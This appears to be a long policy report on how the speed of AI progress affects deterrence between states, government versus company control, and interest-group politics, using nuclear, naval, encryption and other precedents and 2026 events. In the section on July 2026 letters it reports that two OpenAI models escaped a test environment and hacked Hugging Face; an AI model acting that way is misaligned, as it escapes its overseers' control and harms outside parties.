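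The threat depends on noticing a dangerous project in time. On the invented capability index from the beginning of the report, AI became alarming at level 60 and reached level 100 40 months later on the steady path, or about three and a half months later on the late one. Suppose a rival's intelligence agencies need two months to confirm what is happening, its leaders need one month to decide, and preparing a response takes three more. On the steady path, the rival acts with 34 months to spare. On the late path, it acts about two and a half months too late. If it had prepared its response in advance, it would act with about two weeks to spare.

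The state could act on earlier signs, but these would be less reliable. Suppose ten of 100 large AI projects are about to start a fast take-off. Intelligence agencies identify eight of the ten but also suspect nine of the 90 harmless ones. The state would then disrupt 17 projects, more than half of them harmless. Each mistake could provoke retaliation, and the target might conclude that restraint offers no protection.

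A successful disruption also delays more progress in a fast take-off. At today's pace, a three-month setback amounts to less than one doubling of METR's time horizon. If capability doubled every month, it would amount to three doublings. But the leader might still be ahead after the setback. Chinese developers trail American ones by about seven months, so a three-month setback would not close the gap, and China would have to repeat the disruption against an opponent that now expected it.

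The threat must also be credible. States have attacked weapons programmes before: Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment plant. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

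Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it is harder to use as a deterrent. A threat deters only if the other side knows who is making it, and a saboteur usually wants to avoid blame. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, notes that attacks of uncertain origin are also hard to deter with threats of retaliation. States might then regularly sabotage one another's projects without deterring anyone.

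Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop American progress. China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first, copy what it can and put the technology to better use. A follower that disrupts the leader loses discoveries it could have copied. Sabotage is therefore less attractive while copying is quick, but it becomes much more attractive if the leader starts to pull away and keeps its methods secret.

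A threat to act against a dangerous AI project is most reliable in a slow take-off, when states have time to find the project and confirm that it is dangerous. In a fast take-off, they have more reason to act but much less time, so they would have to decide in advance, on evidence they might not have.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was once in the position of the declining state in Fearon's model. In 1945 it alone had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too, but they disagreed about when. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take the Soviet Union 20 years.

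In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test a few days later, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave the old dates.

Some Americans had wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Groves argued soon after the war that the United States should destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, also favoured a confrontation with Stalin. Hendrycks and colleagues cite his position as a precedent in connection with AI. President Truman's government never adopted preventive war. The policy paper NSC 68 rejected it in April 1950, and that September the air force suspended the head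 of its war college after he publicly offered to destroy the Soviet nuclear sites.

The military odds help explain this restraint. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by themselves make it surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Truman and many of his advisers also thought that starting such a war would be wrong, a motive that Fearon's model leaves out.

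The United States also tried to negotiate over nuclear weapons, the source of the shift. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. A UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

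The two sides distrusted each other for many reasons, but the order of the steps also created a commitment problem. The American proposal required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme and trust the United States to disarm later. The Soviet proposal required the United States to disarm first and trust a closed country to accept inspection afterwards.

American officials' beliefs about the speed of the Soviet nuclear programme mattered more than its actual speed. They expected the American nuclear monopoly to last until 1953, so they had little reason to start a terrible war in 1949. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb earlier than they expected, it was too late to prevent the first one. Calls for preventive war then grew louder, while the Soviet arsenal was still tiny.

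The case also supports Fearon's view that a technological lead turns into power slowly. The United States still had a nuclear monopoly when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but its few bombs did not deter the blockade, and it supplied the city by airlift. The monopoly lasted four years, which was too short to turn a scientific lead into a decisive military one.

A four-year lead, like the one the United States had over the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, would be much larger in AI. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. At today's rate of one doubling every four months, it would double 12 times in four years, growing by a factor of about 4,000. Bomb-makers had to produce scarce material for each new weapon, whereas a company with enough chips can run many copies of a new model as soon as training ends. Radioactive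 debris revealed the first Soviet test within days, but nothing comparable would show that a developer had automated its research.

### The battleship race after HMS *Dreadnought*

In some ways, a new kind of battleship is a closer parallel to an AI breakthrough, because it can make earlier battleships obsolete. Britain began building HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and had it in service by December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them.

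Britain had roughly twice as many of the older battleships as Germany, but most of that advantage disappeared once navies began to count only the new type, which they called dreadnoughts. Britain's lead was then one ship to none. Critics at home complained that the navy had given up its superiority, but other countries were already working on similar designs. If Britain had waited, it might have lost its old advantage without gaining a head start in the new type.

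Germany had to redesign its ships and widen the Kiel Canal to let them through. It began building its first dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907, about 20 months after Britain, and the first entered service in October 1909, 34 months after HMS *Dreadnought*. In 1908 Germany increased its programme to four large warships a year. British ministers feared in 1909 that Germany was secretly building even faster. They had been arguing over whether to order four new ships or six, and they ordered eight, although the German acceleration they feared did not happen.

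By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster type of large warship), and Germany had 17. Britain's lead of about 1.7 to 1 was not much smaller than its lead in older ships. The dreadnought had made those ships obsolete, but Britain still had the shipyards, money and determination to stay ahead. By then Germany had moved money back to its army.

Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain launch a preventive attack to destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. By Fisher's account, the king told him he must be mad. German naval planners worried about such an attack during what they called the "danger zone", the years before their fleet could defend itself.

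Britain could wait because the shift was slow and easy to follow. A battleship took two or three years to build, and attachés could see it on the slipway. If Germany started more ships, Britain could order more before the German ones were ready. The naval race worsened relations, but most historians don't regard it as the immediate cause of the war. By 1914 German generals were more worried about Russia, which planned to complete a large expansion of its army by 1917. Many historians think this fear made them more willing to risk war while they still had a chance of winning, which is closer to what Fearon's theory predicts.

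States and companies that trail in AI can respond much faster than Germany did to HMS Dreadnought. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one about four months later. Such fast responses make an advance that resets the competition less useful to whoever makes it. But AI progress is much harder to see than a ship under construction. A rival can observe new data centres without knowing what the models inside them can do. Britain overestimated German shipbuilding in 1909 even though each ship took years to build. Governments that have to judge a rival's software within weeks could make far larger mistakes.

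### States without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier AI developer on their territory and can only react to what the leading states do. Europe is better placed than most, but *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) estimates that European AI companies trail the frontier by 6–12 months and that only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure is in Europe. The paper warns that Europe may have to choose between depending heavily on foreign AI and losing economic and strategic weight.

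If Europe's models are 6–12 months behind the frontier, frontier models are 1.4 to 2 times as capable when capability doubles every year, and 64 to about 4,000 times as capable when it doubles every month. In a slow take-off, a government can rent foreign models, train its own engineers and gain a good deal from wide adoption, but in a fast one the government depends on the leader's willingness to sell access at all.

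Some of these states control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes equipment for producing advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture them. Cutting off supplies would hurt the leading developers over several years, but it would have little effect during a take-off of a few months, because they could continue with the chips they already had. A government that wanted to use this power would have to act before it knew whether a fast take-off was coming.

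States also plan slowly. The EU sets its long-term budget for seven years at a time, and AI forecasts can change by decades within that period. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that she now expected it in 2026.

Nuclear-armed states without a frontier AI developer have more protection. Russia developed new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a long-range underwater drone, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. If Fearon is right, such countermeasures would let it resist coercion on its most important interests even if it fell far behind in AI. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor advanced AI would have to rely on an ally, and if it doubted that ally, it would have a stronger reason to seek its own nuclear weapons.

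States outside the race could also disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government should expect sabotage if any rival finds its AI project intolerable. An understanding between the United States and China would therefore not fully protect either of them, because a third state with capable hackers might still sabotage one of their projects.

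## Governments and companies: who gains control

Most frontier developers are American, but the US government controls them only loosely. In 2026 the companies still decided which models to train, when to release them and who could use them. The government could ask them to change a decision, threaten them or buy from them, but no law let it stop a release.

The rate of AI progress could shift the balance of power between governments and companies in either direction. Some people expect rapid progress to leave governments too far behind to catch up, while others expect it to frighten governments into taking over. People also disagree about slow progress, because it gives officials time to write rules and companies time to build political influence.

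### How speed could favour either side

One reason to think fast progress favours companies is that legislation is slow. If a bill takes three years to come into force and capability doubles every four months, the models it governs will be about 500 times as capable, on that measure, as those that existed when it was drafted. Another reason is that the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that built them.

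The argument also depends on companies being free to do whatever the law doesn't yet forbid. But nobody may sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical approval time at seven to eight years in both the United States and Europe. If AI suddenly produced many more drug candidates, slow regulators would gain power, because every company would have to wait for their approval.

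Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects fast progress to put governments in charge of AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasons that superintelligence would decide who wins wars and that no start-up could protect it from foreign spies, so officials would not leave it in private hands once they took it seriously. He thinks they might change their minds as abruptly as they did over Covid in early 2020. The companies might agree to merge their research, or work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, but he doesn't expect soldiers to seize data centres.

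The AI Futures Project is less sure that officials would go that far. In its *AI 2027* scenario, the president considers nationalising the leading company but holds off after technology executives warn that this would ruin it.

A government also needs the legal power to take over. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so, and the companies got their mills back. Congress could authorise an AI project, but it would have to share the president's alarm and act quickly.

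Slow progress could help governments by giving them time to hire specialists, see what goes wrong, write rules and correct them after the first court cases. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. If progress is slow, officials see more of the effects before AI reaches its most dangerous stage. The extra time helps only if officials use it and companies don't gain influence faster than agencies gain knowledge.

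Companies would have the means to gain influence, because they would earn large profits for years while hospitals, armies and tax offices came to rely on their models. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) reviews similar arguments about multinational corporations, which hold that governments may weaken their rules to attract companies, that companies may capture the agencies that oversee them, and that the largest firms may have more resources than the state. The political economist Susan Strange wrote that states were becoming "merely the handmaidens of firms". Other scholars think the state's role has changed but is as important as ever.

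### What decides between these arguments

A government that can test models itself doesn't have to take a company's word for what they can do. It also needs legal authority, or companies can ignore its findings. A government will hesitate to punish a company whose product it can't do without, though a company that sells mainly to the government will also hesitate to defy it. A visible crisis can make politicians act within weeks on something they have ignored for years.

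Fast progress makes a sudden crisis more likely but makes the other conditions harder to meet. Officials' knowledge goes out of date sooner, laws lag further behind the technology, and the best model is harder to replace with a rival's. A government that hasn't prepared could therefore be alarmed enough to act but have little power to do so.

### Aerospace

Leung studied three American technologies that were commercially valuable and important to national security. The US government dominated the first, aerospace, from the start of the space age. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within ten months, the United States had set up a new military research agency and Congress had created NASA.

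This is good evidence that alarm can make a government take charge quickly. But the government left a good deal to companies, which already had much of the expertise. In 1959 the major telecommunications firms spent more on space research than NASA did. Congress considered bills for private and for state ownership of satellite communications. In 1962 it compromised by creating COMSAT, a profit-making company with an effective monopoly, private and public shareholders and presidential supervision.

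The balance shifted toward companies as space technology became cheaper and the Cold War ended. In 1996, 39 years after Sputnik, commercial revenue from space exceeded government revenue for the first time. The armed forces came to depend on commercial satellites for about 80% of their capacity to transmit communications and images.

Even so, the government kept control over exports. In 1996 it moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which made it easier for American companies to work with Chinese ones. In April 1998 the public learned that prosecutors were investigating two satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, for helping China find the cause of a rocket failure. Congress returned licensing to the State Department that autumn, and the companies accepted the change without much protest.

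Leung's explanation is that the government was still a very important customer. It also had the licensing powers it needed and only had to apply them more strictly. The stricter export rules may have hurt American companies, whose share of the world satellite market fell from 65% in 1997–99 to 40% in 2001–02. But foreign competitors were growing anyway, so the rules probably didn't cause all of the loss.

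### Biotechnology

Researchers had most of the control over early biotechnology, while the government paid for much of their work. When scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, they agreed on safety precautions themselves, and public concern soon subsided. Private investment shifted control towards companies from about 1980, some 27 years after the discovery of DNA's structure.

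The anthrax letters of 2001 led the government to become involved again after another 21 years. It began to restrict some experiments and the movement of dangerous materials, and it wanted vaccines and treatments that had hardly any other buyers. Congress created an agency in 2006 to develop them with industry, as part of an effort that cost about $6 billion between 2004 and 2013.

Many companies were reluctant to take part. The average return in 2001 was 31.8% for a successful biotechnology company, compared with 8.5% for a major defence contractor. Legislators therefore proposed offering biotechnology companies terms closer to those of the commercial market. The crisis had given the government more authority over research but had also made it more dependent on industry.

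### How the US government lost control of encryption

Before the 1970s, the US government controlled almost all American cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed the leading experts and kept their work secret. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another for opening them, so two strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. Within two years, three researchers at MIT had worked out a practical version.

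The NSA tried to stop such research with legal claims it could not sustain. In 1977 it told an official at the National Science Foundation, the main public funder, that federal law gave it exclusive control over cryptography research. It backed down when he challenged the claim. An NSA employee warned the organisers of an academic conference that they might break export law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency imposed secrecy on two private inventions, then gave way after public protests. It eventually settled for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily and suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them.

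The NSA had more success with technical standards. In 1977 the US government adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard. At the NSA's insistence, IBM had cut the key to 56 bits, less than half its original length. Every bit removed halves the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so many people suspected that the NSA wanted a code it could break. But computers kept improving. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, the cost of trying every key falls by a factor of about 16,000 in 21 years. By 1998 a civil-liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, could break the standard with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

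In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip for telephones and similar devices. The chip would encrypt conversations strongly, but the government would hold copies of the keys, which investigators could obtain with legal authorisation. Companies didn't have to use the chip, so the administration offered easier export licences for products that contained it.

The plan had little support outside the security agencies. Of 320 formal comments, all but two were negative, and a poll found that 80% of the public opposed it. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones that American officials could listen to. Researchers at AT&T then found that users could easily bypass the feature that gave investigators access. The Justice Department had agreed to buy 9,000 devices to start the market, but companies sold fewer than 8,000 others. A second scheme, announced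 in 1996, would have let private third parties hold the keys, but it also failed.

Export controls lasted longer because they had a firm legal basis. Americans could use strong encryption at home, but companies could export only much weaker versions. To save money, many companies made a single weak product for both markets, so the export rules also limited the encryption available in the United States. The FBI acknowledged that the rules may well have slowed the spread of encryption there.

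But by 1994 a trade association had counted 210 cryptographic products made abroad, compared with 288 in the United States, so foreigners could buy elsewhere. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had also released a free encryption program in 1991 that spread worldwide over the internet. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded an appeals court that the export rules violated his right to publish his code. The administration relaxed the controls in 1998 and dropped most of them in January 2000, 24 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

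The NSA still got access in other ways. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had secretly weakened encryption standards and products and worked with some companies to read protected communications. The leak made customers more suspicious, and large technology companies responded by encrypting more. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after finding another way in.

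Slow progress did not help the US government keep control of encryption. In the 17 years between the invention of public-key cryptography and the Clipper chip, the government lost its monopoly on expertise, while banks and software companies gained strong reasons to oppose it. Its strongest powers covered exports, not domestic use. Members of Congress and even some federal agencies sided with industry. No crisis in the 1990s made the public accept the government's plans, and the old export controls did not return after the attacks of September 2001.

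Frontier AI should be easier to control than encryption because training a frontier model takes a large data centre, whereas a student could write an encryption program on a home computer. But once a developer releases a model's weights, the model is as easy to copy as an encryption program. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If that gap persists, a government that restricts a closed model will delay wide access to the same capability by only about that long.

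### The White House and Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, soon after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software, the White House asked the company not to give more customers access to it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials seemed to fear the wrong people would gain this ability. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers as well as the government.

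The White House had no specific authority to block a release and no fixed threshold for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that risked worsening its already poor relationship with the White House. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer's Shakeel Hashim accepted that companies shouldn't decide alone who gets such powerful tools, but objected to leaving the decision to officials' discretion.

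The request did not keep similar models off the market for long. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as the first public model of the Mythos class. The White House may have been content with the release, but it had no legal power to forbid it.

Anthropic's relationship with the government was poor partly because of its dispute with the Defense Department. In February, Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum over military use of its models. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger government systems. Yet by the time of the Mythos request, the White House was reportedly preparing guidance that would let agencies use the model anyway. NSA staff were testing it and were reportedly impressed by how quickly it found flaws.

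The US government was also trying to depend less on any one developer. A draft White House memo told agencies to use several AI providers, and Google angered some of its employees by agreeing to let the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes. Leung had predicted in 2019 that some AI companies would refuse military work on ethical grounds while others accepted it readily, and that researchers would lose influence. A company that refuses has little bargaining power if a rival offers a comparable model. It could have much more in a fast take-off, because the second-best model might be far worse.

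### From requests to a voluntary accord

An executive order of 2 June made the improvised request a standing one. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Its measures against criminals are stronger, because it makes enforcing cybercrime laws a priority, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

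At today's pace, METR's time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days, so a 30-day government review sets a developer back fairly little. If capability doubled every month, newer models could be twice as capable by the time officials finished. Developers would then have a much stronger reason to skip a voluntary review.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

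The Accord could still gain some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might, for example, find a developer negligent for skipping an audit that its main rivals had all agreed to.

An executive order signed the same day directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but placed no obligations on companies. It also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. A new definition could change which products existing laws cover, but only Congress can adopt one.

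Officials met the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates for carrying out the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance, also by that January date. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and missing a deadline would not break any law.

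### Why binding laws came later

Voluntary measures followed Mythos within months, but most binding rules for general-purpose AI took much longer. The table counts the time to each federal measure from Mythos and the time to each law from the release of ChatGPT, which made general-purpose models a widespread political concern.

| AI development | Government action | Time between them | Binding? |
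|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | White House request to limit access, spring 2026 | Weeks | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Executive order on reviews before release, June 2026 | About 2 months | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | First internal standards due under the Accord, January 2027 | About 9 months | No |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | California's SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 37 months | Yes |
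| ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | 44 months | Yes |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect, January 2027 | 49 months | Yes |

The comparison is a little unfair to legislators, since ChatGPT was much less alarming than Mythos. It still shows that alarm can speed up a government's decisions without giving it the power to enforce them. Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, and American officials became more alarmed in 2026, as he expected. But they have so far relied on the companies' cooperation rather than starting a state project.

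The EU has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models, although it has few leading developers. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no special rules for these models, and negotiators added those rules later. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. American developers must comply if they want to sell in Europe. A company could respond by keeping its best model out of Europe, which would be a bigger threat if that model were far better than the alternatives.

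The EU has also delayed the same law's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants. These were due to start in August 2026 as well, but will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay of 16 to 24 months equals four to six doublings of METR's time horizon at the current pace. Regulators and companies have longer to prepare, but the rules will apply to very different systems from those lawmakers had in mind.

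American states have mostly chosen to require transparency from AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois passed a transparency law in 2026. These laws may help officials learn more, but they don't let a state block a dangerous model. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

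The federal government has also opposed some state rules. Colorado passed a broader AI law, and when Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. Colorado's governor was already planning to revise the law. As with encryption, companies benefit when different parts of the government disagree.

### Amodei's account of the mismatch

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress may need to act. He thinks this slowness is often justified, because governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. But he worries that even the early actions of 2026 were at least a year behind AI.

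He also explains why earlier laws might have failed. In 2023 and 2024, AI looked to most policymakers like another consumer technology, and even people who expected serious dangers didn't know what form they would take. Anthropic found with its own safety policy that detailed requirements could take up most of the effort and still miss some of the biggest risks. Laws are harder to revise than company policies. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules first, so that later laws could draw on what companies disclosed.

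Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. It would have more legal authority than when it made the Mythos request, but less discretion in using it.

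The Decoder reports that Anthropic's legislative proposal would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluators.

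Fixed thresholds go out of date, much as the 56-bit key did. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about a ninth as many in two years. Anthropic proposes to review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on capability. A developer that gave away a powerful open-weight model might still fall outside the rules because it earns and spends too little. Six months between reports is also a long time at today's pace, since METR's time horizon almost triples in that time.

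Critics question both Anthropic's motives and its view of the world. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. The thresholds weaken that charge, because they would cover Anthropic and exempt small competitors. But a growing rival would face the full compliance costs as soon as it crossed them, while Anthropic would already have the necessary staff and procedures. The Decoder sees Cold War thinking in the essay's plan for an alliance of democracies that denies AI technology to its adversaries. It also notes that Anthropic had filed for its share listing earlier the same month.

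Amodei worries that companies could capture the state, as some did in America's Gilded Age, or acquire powers like those of the East India Company. He also worries that AI could free rulers from depending on people, because automated weapons might obey unlawful orders that soldiers would refuse. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, and citizens to have AI at least as capable as whatever the government uses against them in a legal dispute. Access to such AI would matter more in a fast take-off, when even a slightly older model might be far weaker. If the government ran the only frontier project, as Aschenbrenner expects, it would also decide which models citizens could use against it.

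## How interest groups respond to speed

New powers over AI companies need political support, and the groups that want or oppose them organise at very different speeds. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake usually organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a bill would cost four AI companies $250 million each, and a $20 million campaign would defeat it. Each company would gain from the campaign even if it paid for all of it. If the bill would also benefit 100 million people by $20 each, their total gain would be $2 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But hardly anyone would spend a weekend campaigning for $20 that they would get anyway if others did the work.

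Large groups do organise, but Olson thought they usually need benefits that only members receive, such as a union's legal help. Building an organisation that can offer these benefits takes years, so fast progress should favour groups that are small or already organised. Slow progress gives workers and consumers time to organise, but also gives established groups time to strengthen their position. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson argued that stable countries accumulate interest groups over decades and that these groups slow the adoption of new technology. If so, a slow take-off would meet more organised resistance than a fast one.

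The dilemma that Amodei cites comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The longer a technology's harm takes to become clear, the more people depend on the technology by then. Suppose the harm becomes clear after two years and businesses become dependent after six, which leaves campaigners four years to act. If everything happens four times as fast, the harm is clear after six months, businesses are dependent after 18 months, and campaigners have one year. A trade association could still act in that time, but a union that needs two years to recruit members could not.

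The harm from AI and businesses' dependence on it may not speed up equally. If models become dangerous within months while businesses take years to rely on them, restrictions would disrupt few people. That would make fast progress easier to control than slow progress with wide adoption.

A sudden shock could also upset Olson's prediction. After a disaster, millions of people see at once that they have something at stake, and they share a demand. Fast progress makes such a shock more likely, whereas people may get used to the small changes that come with slower progress. But alarm fades, so a shock helps most if some organisation already has a proposal.

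### Nuclear power after two accidents

In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that political support for building AGI is much less secure than AI developers think. A new majority could reverse the last one's policy, and an accident could quickly turn the public against AI. Even if companies build AGI, people whose jobs or way of life it threatens may resist its use. His example is the American longshoremen's union, which kept ports from automating even though rival ports abroad had already automated. He expects AI to threaten far more people than port automation did, and those people to be richer and more visible. He doesn't think a fast take-off would avoid these political problems, because frightened people can do damage at any stage.

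Leicht's main precedent is nuclear power. He writes that its growth stalled in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and that the Soviet Union became wary of it after Chernobyl in 1986.

In the United States, reactor orders had collapsed well before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they cancelled more than 40 between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made it very expensive to finance a plant for the years it took to build. Construction costs were rising too. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that, among reactors finished before the accident, those begun in 1972 cost almost three times as much as those begun in 1967, after adjusting for inflation.

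The accident led regulators to stop issuing operating licences for about a year and then demand costly changes to plants under construction. The cost of these plants rose by a further 50–200%, but costs were already rising, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the accident caused. New orders stalled, for reasons that mostly came before the accident, but utilities still completed about 50 of the unfinished reactors, and nuclear power's share of American electricity grew from 11% in 1979 to 19% in 1990.

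The Three Mile Island accident gave local opponents a new way to fight nuclear plants. Regulators began to require emergency plans for the area around each plant, and in 1983 Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in the plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The owner finished the plant at a cost of about $6 billion but never opened it commercially.

Chernobyl had a clearer effect in some countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy had shut its last reactors by 1990. The Soviet Union abandoned several planned plants as protest became possible, and Ukraine's parliament banned new reactors in 1990. But the Soviet economy was also failing, and Ukraine lifted its ban three years later when it was short of energy. France, Japan and South Korea kept building reactors.

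The accidents therefore support a weaker version of Leicht's claim. They did most harm to nuclear power where its economic case was already weakening, or where the public could vote while still alarmed. AI revenue is growing several-fold a year, so AI would have many more defenders after an accident than American reactors had in 1979. But data centres, like reactors, need permission from people who live nearby.

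### Two letters in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About a week later, on 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic.

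AI researchers are the kind of group Olson expected to organise easily. There are only a few thousand of them at the leading companies, many know one another, and their employers can't easily replace them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they also had help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. One Google signatory thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

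*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that the letter asked nobody to slow down immediately and that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it, so employees risked little by signing. A better sign of employees' power is that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to an anti-regulation political committee after staff objected. But they haven't changed what most of their colleagues work on. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated in August that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working to keep self-improving AI aligned and under control.

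Shavit's estimate appears in Zvi's post *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which argues that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will improve. Many opponents of the letter want progress at a pace they consider fast, and many signatories would welcome that pace too but expect a far faster one. Dean Ball, who signed, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still well above today's.

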